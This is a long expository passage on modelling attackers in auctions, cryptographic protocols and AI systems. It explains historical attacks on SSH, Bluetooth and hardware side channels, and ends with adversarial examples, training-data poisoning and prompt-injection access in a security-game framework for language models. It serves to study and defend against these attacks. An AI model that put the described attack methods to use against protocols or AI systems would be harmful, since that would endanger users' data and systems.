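Ferreira and Weinberg prove that such a fine exists if the bidders' values have a *monotone hazard rate*. The hazard rate at x measures how likely a value is to be almost exactly x, given that it is at least x. Monotone means that this rate never falls as x rises, so very high values are rare. Under this condition, the fine can equal the best price to ask a single bidder, however many bidders there are. For values spread evenly from 0 to 100, that price is 50.

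Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, give a short proof. It uses a quantity that Myerson introduced in 1981, the *virtual value*

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. Myerson showed that the expected revenue of a truthful auction equals the winner's expected virtual value. The best auction therefore sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive. For values spread evenly from 0 to 100, φ(v) = 2v − 100.

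Suppose every bid except Ann's is held constant, including the auctioneer's fake ones. Let β be the price Ann must beat if the auctioneer reveals all the fake bids.

1. If Ann's value v is above β, she wins anyway. Hiding fake bids can only lower her price and add fines, so the auctioneer does best to reveal them all. This amounts to running a truthful auction with a different minimum price.
2. If v is below β, Ann can win only if the auctioneer hides at least one fake bid. The auctioneer then collects at most v − 50, because Ann won't pay more than v and the fine is 50.
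3. For any v of at least 50, v − 50 is no more than 2v − 100. The hazard-rate condition guarantees the matching inequality for other distributions.

Cheating therefore earns, on average, no more than the winning bidders' total virtual value, which the honest auction already maximizes.

For other distributions, the result depends on how fast φ rises:

| Rise in φ per unit of v | Does a fine make the auction credible? |
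|---|---|
| At least 1 (monotone hazard rate) | Yes |
| At least α, for some α between 0 and 1 | Nearly: honesty earns at least a share 1 − ε of what cheating could, with a fine that grows with the number of bidders and as ε shrinks |
| Never negative, but with no positive minimum | Not always: for one such distribution, every fine fails |

Every fine fails for the distribution in which the value exceeds x with probability 1/x. Every asking price earns the seller 1 on average. If the fine is 1 million for each hidden bid, the seller can commit to ten fake bids, the first at 100 million and each of the others at 100 times the one before. When the real bid is below 100 million, the seller reveals all the fakes and gives up the sale. When it is higher, the seller reveals the fakes below it, hides the rest and pays the fines. A real bid that high comes only once in 100 million auctions on average,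 but the seller still averages at least 9.8 per auction after fines.

No real bidder has values like these. Ferreira and Weinberg note that if values have an upper limit, a fine above that limit always works. In practice, the difficulty is the size of the fine, because each bidder must be able to pay it even if they only lost their connection.

The second round also weakens the promise to bidders that truthful bidding is best whatever the others do. A rival might plan to hide her bid if she receives one particular commitment, and a bidder could then do better by sending her that commitment than by bidding truthfully. Truthful bidding is best only if the other bidders follow the protocol.

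With several items for sale, the auctioneer has more ways to cheat. One with k identical prints can announce k + 1 and have a fake bidder win one. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the same fine works if all messages go on a public ledger and the rule about who can win together is a *matroid*, a class that includes "any k bidders". Under a monotone hazard rate, no smaller fine is enough. If the auctioneer talks to bidders privately, the fine may have to be larger, because different bidders can receive different fake bids.

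### Winning moves that nobody can find

Ferreira and Weinberg call their auction *computationally credible* because cheating remains possible in principle. In the Pedersen scheme, every bid has some value of r that fits a given commitment, so an auctioneer who committed to a fake bid of 11 could reveal it as 9 by using the right r. The theorem leaves out this move only because finding that r would take too much computation.

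Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, describe a game that isolates this point. One player picks a secret number x and announces f(x), where f is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The other player wins by naming x. In ordinary game theory the second player always wins, because the right answer is one of the available moves. A player with limited computing power can do little better than guess. If both players choose at random, they are in a *computational Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient strategy.

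This way of shrinking the strategy set causes a problem in games with several steps. Game theorists usually require each player's strategy to be best after every possible sequence of moves, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. But for any announced f(x), there is a short program that prints the right x, so no fixed strategy is best after every announcement. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which excludes a threat only if the other player could profit by ignoring it.

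### Moves that cryptography leaves open

On a blockchain, users bid to have their transactions included in the next block, which has room for only k of them. The auctioneer is the *miner* who assembles the block. The miner can add fake bids, leave out real ones, or make a side deal with users. Shi, Chung and Wu (2022), in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, start from two impossibility results that Chung and Shi had proved for auctions in which neither a single user nor a miner working with one user can gain by cheating:

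- The miner must earn nothing from the bids.
- If space in the block is limited, no useful auction of this kind exists.

Shi and colleagues then let the miners run the auction together by *secure multiparty computation*, in which several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing them to one another. This forces players to choose their bids before seeing anyone else's, and it prevents anyone from changing how the auction picks the winners once the bids are in.

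The second impossibility result then no longer holds when a miner colludes with only one user. The auction sets a fixed price, picks k users at random from those willing to pay it, and destroys their payments. It works even if the bids leak, so the benefit comes from enforcing the selection rule, not from secrecy.

Secure computation doesn't stop two users from colluding. Suppose a block has three places at a price of 5, and four users want one. One values a place at 25 and her friend values one at exactly 5. If both bid, she gets a place three times in four and gains 15 on average, while her friend gains nothing either way. If the friend stays out, she is certain of a place and gains 20. Computing the result correctly doesn't prevent this, because the friend cheats by not bidding. Shi and colleagues prove that no useful auction prevents collusion of this kind when space is limited, even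 with secure computation.

The miner's revenue also stays at zero. If it rose with a user's bid, the miner and that user could profit by agreeing to raise the bid slightly.

Both barriers weaken if the designer tolerates small gains from cheating. Shi and colleagues' *diluted* auction fills up the pool of bids with blanks before drawing the winners. If no bid can exceed 25 and the designer accepts gains of up to 0.5, their formula gives a pool of 18 in the example above. Each user then has a 3 in 18 chance of winning whether or not the friend bids, and the miner can keep 0.5 for each winning bid. The drawback is that most of the block stays empty when few people bid.

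### Attackers who want something

So far, cryptography has restricted what selfish players can do. Some cryptographers have instead made assumptions about what an attacker wants. These assumptions allow protocols that would be impossible or too slow against a *malicious* attacker, who may do anything for any reason.

In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), Halpern and Teague studied secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that only a large enough group of holders can recover it. Standard protocols assume that a certain number of holders are honest. Halpern and Teague assume instead that each holder wants to learn the secret and, as a second priority, wants as few others as possible to learn it.

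Suppose three people each hold a share of a secret and need all three shares to learn it. If everyone sends their share at the same moment, staying silent is never worse and may be better, because someone who stays silent while the other two send learns the secret alone. Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows when the protocol must end. Nobody sends anything useful in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a known time limit works for such players.

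Their solution is to make the final round unpredictable. In a simplified version, each player tosses a coin and sends their share only on heads, then everyone reveals their coins. If someone has cheated, the others stop for good. If nobody has cheated but the secret is still unknown, the players receive new shares and try again. A player who gets heads and stays silent learns the secret alone with probability 1/4, when both other coins are heads. Otherwise, the others notice and nobody learns it. If the secret is worth 1 to a player when everyone learns it and 0 when nobody does, the player gains by cheating only if learning it alone is worth more than 4.

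In this version, when exactly two coins land heads, the player with tails learns the secret alone without cheating. The full protocol prevents this by combining the coins before anyone sends a share. Its coins land heads with an adjustable probability α, and it takes 5/α³ rounds on average. If learning the secret alone were worth 6, α would have to be about 0.3, and the protocol would take about 185 rounds.

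This approach doesn't require players to be honest on principle, but the designer must know roughly how much each player values being the only one to learn the secret. A player who wants everyone to fail can also make that happen by staying silent.

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell assume less about motive. Their *covert* attacker is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. A protocol has a *deterrence factor* of ε if the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

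In their example, one party encrypts a program so that another can run it without seeing the first party's data. A dishonest party could send a faulty program, so the protocol requires two copies, and the receiver opens one at random to check it. A sender who spoils one copy gets caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The weakest variant of the two-copy protocol takes twice the work of one that assumes everybody follows the instructions, and all the variants take much less work than the methods then known for malicious attackers.

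In exchange, the protocol allows some cheating to succeed. An attacker who doesn't mind getting caught may still learn the others' private data or bias the result. The figure ε holds for every efficient attacker, and motive matters only for the conclusion that nobody will try to cheat. As with the fine for suppressing Ben's bid, the penalty must be larger if detection is less likely.

Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, gets the penalty from a deposit that each party pays. He combines these deposits with covert protocols that produce evidence of cheating that outsiders can check. His scheme doesn't contradict Halpern and Teague's impossibility result, because he assumes that enough money can make up for any outcome, and they do not. He also proves that the largest penalty must grow in proportion to the desired level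 of security.

A fine puts a price on a forbidden move but leaves it available. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, recall an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which a nursery fined parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as a charge for extra childcare and came even later. They did not return to their old habits when the nursery dropped the fine.

Azouvi and Hicks also describe *rational protocol design*, which Juan Garay and colleagues proposed in 2013. It treats security as a game in which the designer publishes a protocol, and the attacker reads it and then chooses any efficient program to attack it. The protocol has *attack-payoff security* if the attacker has no incentive to deviate from it. The order of play and the limit on computing power match Goldreich's account, but the designer must also specify what each kind of break is worth to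 the attacker. The designer can then accept a protocol that the usual definition would reject, provided that any break would leave the attacker worse off.

The guarantee fails if the assumed payoffs are wrong. Azouvi and Hicks put the cost of controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power for an hour at about $670,000 in May 2019. That might deter someone who only wants to earn mining rewards, but not someone who stands to make more than that elsewhere if the currency fails.

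## How have guarantees against bounded attackers failed?

Attackers have broken systems that had security proofs while staying within the proofs' limits on time and queries. Sometimes they had access that the interface left out, and sometimes the proof was wrong or covered a slightly different system. Researchers have also found faster ways to solve problems that such proofs assume are hard.

### A channel missing from the interface

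SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, splits traffic into packets and encrypts each one. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that an attacker with enough control over the network could tell which of two chosen messages the standard version had encrypted. They also proved that any of several small changes would prevent this, even against an attacker with a decryption oracle.

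In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, went further and recovered parts of messages. Their attack worked on OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80 percent of SSH implementations. The same technique worked on the obvious implementation of a version of SSH that the 2002 paper had proved secure.

The attack exploits how SSH handles packet lengths. The first 32 bits of each packet contain its length, and SSH encrypts them to make it harder for eavesdroppers to see where packets begin and end. Each packet also comes with an authentication tag, a short code computed from the contents and a secret key, which lets the receiver detect changes. The receiver can't check the tag until the whole packet has arrived, so it must decrypt the length and act on it first.

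By default, OpenSSH encrypted packets in a mode called CBC, which mixes each block of the message with the ciphertext block before it. Let c₁, c₂, … be the ciphertext blocks and D the block cipher's decryption function. The receiver recovers message block i as

pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(cᵢ),

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of one block wherever the other has a 1. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block cᵢ whose contents it wants to know.
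2. It sends cᵢ to the server as the first block of a new packet. The server computes p′ = c ⊕ D(cᵢ), where c is the last ciphertext block it received before, and treats the first 32 bits of p′ as the packet's length.
3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time. Once the server has as much data as the length calls for, it checks the tag, finds that it is wrong, and reports an error.
4. The amount of data sent reveals the length, and so the first 32 bits of p′. Since pᵢ = p′ ⊕ c ⊕ cᵢ₋₁, and the attacker has seen both c and cᵢ₋₁, it now knows 32 bits of the original message.

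This takes about 2²⁷ blocks on average, or 2 gigabytes. OpenSSH made it harder by rejecting any length above 2¹⁸ bytes, and any packet that would not fill a whole number of blocks. The SSH standard recommends checking the length early, so that nobody can overload a server with absurd values. But OpenSSH reacted differently to each kind of failure, which gave the attacker another source of information:

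| What the server does | What the attacker learns | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a bad packet length | The length is out of range | Almost 1 |
| Drops the connection without a message, or waits for more data | The length is in range, so its first 14 bits are zeros | 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384 |
| Waits for more data, then reports a bad tag | All 32 bits | 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144 |

A blind guess at 14 bits would be right as often as the attack, but the guesser would not know which guesses were right. For 32 bits, the attack succeeds 16,384 times as often as a guess. Each attempt ends the connection, but under the standard, SSH should reconnect after an error. An attacker could therefore keep trying to recover a password that a computer sends every time it connects.

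None of this requires much computing power, because the attacker mostly counts blocks. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the 2002 model reported every decryption failure to the attacker in the same way. It also left out the fact that an encrypted field determines how much data the server waits for.

OpenSSH's developers had not received the technical details and at first thought the attack was much like the weakness known since 2002. The standard defence against that weakness, sending dummy packets, does not stop the new attack.

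Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then proved SSH in counter mode secure in a model that lets the attacker deliver data piece by piece. Counter mode masks each position in the stream with different bits, so a block that the attacker moves elsewhere decrypts to something unrelated to its original contents. The tag detects the kind of bit-flipping that changed Ann's bid from 10 to 2.

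In 2012 Boldyreva, Degabriele, Paterson and Stam extended the approach to encryption schemes in general. Degabriele (2014) explains in *Authenticated Encryption in Theory and in Practice* that this was necessary because networks may cut a ciphertext into arbitrary pieces before it arrives. The new definitions cover secrecy, hiding where messages begin and end, and resistance to attackers who try to keep the receiver waiting. Degabriele and Paterson also found attacks on IPsec, another widely used security protocol, that fully broke the secrecy of half the configurations its standard allows. These attacks also relied on telling different decryption failures apart, and one used fragments.

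### Power, timing and the trouble with measuring leaks

The SSH attacker used messages that the server sent over the network. Other attackers measure properties of the device itself, such as how long it takes to answer or how much electricity it uses. Cryptographers call these sources of information *side channels*. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives the example of authentication tags. Cryptographers have proved that letting an attacker ask whether a tag is valid does not help it forge one. But a practical attack works by measuring how long the device takes to check each tag.

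Power attacks can recover an AES key even if the cipher is as strong as its designers hoped, because the electricity a chip uses at a given moment depends partly on how many 1s are in the data it is handling. Standaert, Pereira and Yu describe the usual method in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions*. The attacker guesses one byte of the key, predicts the power use that this guess implies, and compares the prediction with measurements. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker scores 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of trying 2¹²⁸ keys.

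In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin (2003) responded by adding physical leakage to the attacker model. Their attacker can see everything that leaks and can choose what to measure next based on earlier measurements. They showed that some basic theorems of cryptography fail against this attacker, but they also constructed a generator of random-looking bits and proved it secure against such an attacker.

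A proof of this kind needs some limit on the leakage, because a device that leaks its whole key can't be secure. Many later proofs assume *bounded leakage*, meaning the attacker learns at most a certain number of bits in total or from each step. Standaert and colleagues object that hardware engineers have no way to check this. In one published attack, the researcher recorded 200,000 power measurements of a microsecond each, totaling more than 1.5 gigabits. Most of that data is unrelated to the key, but an engineer can't inspect it and certify that it contains at most, say, 20 bits of information about a 128-bit key.

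Some proofs use a weaker condition, which allows long measurements if the key still looks almost random to anyone who has seen them. Standaert and colleagues think this is also unrealistic. Suppose each of the ten rounds of AES reveals only the number of 1s among its 128 bits, which takes about 7 bits to write down. By their rough formula, the key's remaining randomness falls from 128 bits to 128 − 10 × 7 = 58. The estimate ignores noise, which helps the defender, but it also assumes one measurement per round, and real attackers take many more.

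A different assumption is *simulatable leakage*. The engineer builds a simulator that produces fake measurements using the wrong key. An attacker receives encryptions with either the real or the fake measurements and has to tell which. If nobody can, the measurements reveal nothing useful about the real key. This is still an assumption, but a laboratory can refute it by telling the real measurements from the fake ones. It applies only to block ciphers, so designers of other schemes have to build on those or find their own test.

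Fixing one leak can make another worse. Koblitz and Menezes describe devices that perform dummy steps so that processing a 0 in the key takes as long as processing a 1. An attacker who can cause a fault in the chip can then find the dummy steps, because a fault in one of them doesn't change the result.

### A hardness assumption that failed by two percent

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers hypothesized that no algorithm can lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too.

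*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October 2026 by solving 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm and checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm. By 14 October, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) had given a shorter argument with weaker exponents.

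Earlier researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for finding triangles in a certain kind of sparse network would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. The task amounts to computing a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Standard fast methods compute every entry, but Claude's algorithm skips steps that contribute only to the unneeded ones. The earlier reductions turned this faster triangle algorithm into faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

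The practical effect is tiny. For a list of 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion, the improvement is

n² / n^1.9992 = (2⁴⁰)^0.0008 = 2^0.032 ≈ 1.02,

so the new method would take about 2 percent fewer steps if each step cost the same. To halve the number of steps, the list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The steps also do not cost the same. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous", so the textbook method remains faster for any list that a computer could store.

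Some cryptography did depend on the hypotheses. A *proof of work* is a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve but is easy to check. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1992 to deter spam, and most cryptocurrencies now use it, commonly with puzzles built from hash functions such as SHA-256, which do not depend on 3SUM. But researchers have designed other puzzles that take about n² steps to solve and about n to check, and proved that anyone who solved them with a lower exponent could also solve 3SUM with a lower exponent.

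That proof no longer supports the original promise, because 3SUM does have a lower exponent. The new 3SUM algorithm does not give anyone a faster way to solve the puzzle, since the reduction only turns puzzle solvers into 3SUM algorithms. The proof still rules out large shortcuts unless 3SUM is much easier than anyone now knows, because a puzzle solver that took n^1.9 steps would lead to a 3SUM algorithm far better than the new one. A designer could therefore keep the proof and restate the promise with an exponent of 1.99, although 1.99 is harder to justify than 2, which matched the obvious method.

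Other versions of the puzzle use the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which the new algorithm doesn't speed up. The main reason for believing that problem is hard was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long it takes to test whether a logical formula can be true. OpenAI has since refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions in a footnote. The strong version implies the weaker one, so the strong version is false too. This doesn't prove that Orthogonal Vectors is easy.

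In *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026) recommend assumptions whose failure would at least yield a useful algorithm. One of their candidates is a function that multiplies a large n × n matrix by a secret list of n numbers. This takes about n² steps. Recovering the secret means solving a system of equations, which took about n^2.372 steps with the fastest published method. OpenAI has now lowered that exponent to 2.25 for complex numbers, and a later paper extends this to every number system the function could use. For a list of 2²⁰ numbers, and ignoring constants, the attacker's work falls from about 174 times the honest user's to 32 times. The function may still be safe by Couteau and colleagues' definition, but its safety margin became much smaller without any change to the function.

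### The findings of December 2026

The 3SUM result is public and anyone can check it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. If so, a hardness assumption failed, rather than a program or a missing channel being at fault.

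The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Post-quantum encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on different mathematics. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities had aimed to complete the switch to it by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

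The statement does not name the affected algorithms or give figures for how much computing an attack would need, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. It also points to two US government notices of 2 December that are hard to reconcile. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

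Secrecy gives defenders time, but it leaves users unable to apply the theorems. A reduction showing that breaking a scheme is as hard as some problem remains valid, but users of the scheme can't tell whether that problem is affected or, if it is, what numbers to put into the bound.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared a separate result about *module lattices*, which underlie several of the post-quantum standards. These are regular grids of points in many dimensions, with extra structure that makes encryption faster. Claude found a quantum attack on some module-lattice problems, and the attack's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard key sizes, vastly more than older attacks need.

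So the attack matters for the asymptotic guarantee but not, so far, for the concrete one. It makes security grow more slowly as each structured component gets larger, but the standards keep the component size fixed and add more components. CIRG expect the attack to improve and say the key question is whether this will make real systems easier to break. They still recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, preferably combined with schemes based on other mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken scheme is easy to replace.

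### Proofs about the wrong system, and wrong proofs

Koblitz and Menezes have collected failures of security proofs since 2004. They would prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because they think "proof" misleads people outside the field, who take it to mean complete certainty.

One of their main examples is Bluetooth, which connects devices such as phones and headsets. To agree on a secret key, two devices each choose a secret number and send each other a point (x, y) on an elliptic curve. Each device then displays six digits computed from both x-coordinates and some random numbers, and the owner confirms that the digits match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure.

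Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An attacker between the two devices replaces both y-coordinates with 0. The digits still match because they do not depend on y. Each device computes the key by multiplying the point it received by its own secret number. If that number is even, a point with y = 0 gives a result that many implementations represent as zero. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time, and both devices then use the key 0, which the attacker knows.

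Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and computed the digits from the whole point, so it applied to a protocol that nobody used. In that protocol, the digits would almost certainly have differed, and the owner would have noticed.

In another case the proof itself was wrong. Hugo Krawczyk designed HMQV, a faster variant of the key-agreement protocol MQV. He left out MQV's check of the other party's public key because his proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included that check to stop a known attack, and the attack worked on some versions of HMQV.

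A correct proof may also promise too little. In the reduction for counter mode, the attacker's advantage was at most about twice the advantage against AES. Other reductions lose far more. Suppose a proof shows that

Adv(A) ≤ 2⁶⁰ × Adv(B),

and that no realistic program B has an advantage above 2⁻⁵⁰ against the hard problem. The bound is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is useless because an advantage can never exceed 1. To guarantee an advantage of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the designer would need a problem on which B's advantage is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and that usually means longer keys and slower encryption. Koblitz and Menezes call this a *tightness gap*, and a reader who sees only the words "provably secure" will not know about it.

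Degabriele accepts many of these points but considers it unfair to conclude that cryptographic design is no more a science than an art. People can see that a reduction is loose or a proof is wrong only because somebody wrote down a definition and a proof. Degabriele takes the complaint about inadequate models seriously, and says that writing definitions "remains an art".

The SSH case supports this reply. Albrecht and colleagues could identify the features missing from the 2002 model, and others had added them within three years, but the attack came first. People relied on Bluetooth's proof for nine years before anyone noticed the difference between the two protocols. An explicit model made the error easier to explain and repair, but it did not ensure that anyone found it in time.

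Computers can now check many proofs line by line, which should make errors like those in HMQV rarer, but machine checking doesn't solve the problem with Bluetooth. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a machine-checked proof still depends on how somebody formulated the theorem, and that experts often have to judge whether the formulation is right.

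### What has held up, and how these failures differ from a missing move

The core reductions have held up better than the models around them. The SSH attack did not break the block cipher, and power attacks bypass AES rather than solve the problem it poses. AES has also withstood direct attack by AI so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds and a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Neither affected systems in use. CIRG report that Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

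These results are encouraging, though they are weaker evidence than decades of failed attacks once seemed to be. Many researchers had considered the triangle problem behind 3SUM one of the most reliably hard in its field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success before Claude found one that worked.

Repairing an interface usually covers more attacks than adding a move to a list. When cryptographers added fragmented delivery to the interface, their new theorems covered every way of cutting up a ciphertext, including ways nobody had tried. An auction designer who learns that bidders can bribe someone to suppress rival bids can add that bribe to the strategy set, but doing so doesn't help the designer predict the next trick.

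A failed hardness assumption can do more damage than a missing move, because one faster algorithm may break every system that relies on the same problem. It can also expose old secrets, whereas a bidder who discovers a new trick can't use it in an auction that has already ended. ABC News reports that, according to the National Security Agency, US adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

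Designers can limit this damage by choosing which guarantee depends on the assumption. The Pedersen commitments in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction need a hardness assumption to be binding but not to be hiding. If someone solved the underlying problem, auctioneers could cheat in later auctions, but an unopened commitment from a finished auction would still reveal nothing about the bid.

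## What has this way of defining attackers achieved against people who attack AI models?

People attack AI models by giving them misleading inputs, getting harmful answers out of them, or stealing them. Researchers have tried to state guarantees against all three kinds of attack, assuming quite different limits on the attacker.

### Guarantees about small changes

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, gives such a proof for a method that works as follows:

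1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the classifier label each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No attacker can alter the result with a change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

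The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula holds because an attacker's change of length r shifts the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, p₁ falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ) and p₂ rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the winning label with at least 91 percent of the vote. A change of length 1.16 could leave the two labels tied at 50 percent each.

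Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the defender has to estimate it. If 688 noisy copies in a row get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident that p₁ is at least 0.99.

The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power or knowledge. Even someone with a copy of the classifier and unlimited time to study it can't alter the label with a change shorter than R. The guarantee therefore has the same form as the theorem about truthful bidding, and the allowed moves are all changes shorter than 1.16.

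That list leaves out some simple moves. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single white pixel black changes its three colour values by 1 each. This change has a length of √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If an attacker instead changes every value in a 224-by-224 colour image equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.003 per value, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

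Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer can write a new message from scratch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons must give at least one convincing real example of a situation where those rules apply. This is a fair objection to calling the certificate a security guarantee. The certificate is still a useful test of reliability, since a classifier that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom.

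Researchers have since certified defences against more kinds of change. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites certified defences against altered patches of an image, image transformations, and changes measured in other ways. But a chatbot's attacker usually writes the whole prompt, so there is no original that the prompt must stay close to. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences which had scored well against known attacks did far worse against attacks adapted to them. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues still call the reliable detection of adversarial content an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

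### A security game for language models

The framework that Villa and colleagues published in March 2026 starts from the attacker's access, as cryptographers do. It divides an AI system's life into learning, which may take several rounds, and inference, when the system answers prompts. The attacker always chooses the prompt. Four flags determine what else it can do:

| Flag | What the attacker can do when it is on |
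|---|---|
| see_model | Inspect the trained model |
| inject_learn | Change the training data |
| inject_infer | Change the material that the model receives along with the prompt, such as a web page |
| black_box | Question the model and study its answers before attacking |

Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot over the internet has the black_box flag, while someone who downloads an open model also has see_model. The first two flags can differ from one round of training to the next. The framework has no setting for an attacker who knows only part of the model's internals.

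Villa and colleagues then define two games. Both use a yes-or-no test, written φ, of whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless.

In the *completeness* game, the system learns from untampered data. A program that hasn't seen the model chooses a prompt and some accompanying material, and the system answers. The system is p-complete if, for every such efficient program, the answer passes φ with probability at least p.

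In the *security* game, an attacker uses whatever access its flags allow and wins if the answer fails φ. A second test excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to output that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that completeness already allows. If a system is 0.98-complete and an attacker makes it fail 10 percent of the time, the advantage is 0.08.

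Completeness must hold for every efficient program, including programs that search for awkward prompts, so a system that answers 98 percent of a test set correctly may be far from 0.98-complete.

One result concerns the privacy of training data. In a standard privacy game, the attacker supplies all but one item of the training set and two candidates for the last item. The referee adds one of the candidates to the set and trains the model on the full set. The attacker then inspects the model and guesses which candidate the referee used. Let ε be the amount by which the best attacker's success rate exceeds one half.

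Villa and colleagues apply this game to a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using n labelled pictures. Suppose we swap the labels one at a time. After n swaps, a good classifier should call every cat a dog. But if no single swap has much effect on the model, n swaps can't have a large effect either. The classifier's probability of being right is therefore at most

1/2 + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and an ε of 0.0001, it is right at most 60 percent of the time. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of privacy fundamentally conflicts with completeness. They suggest removing private data before training, letting only authorised people use a model trained on it, or making φ reject answers that reveal the data.

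Privacy makes the classifier useless only at a cryptographer's standard, where ε is far smaller than 1/n. If ε is 0.001 instead, the bound is 1.5, which rules out nothing. A weaker guarantee, which hides each picture imperfectly, may be compatible with an accurate classifier.

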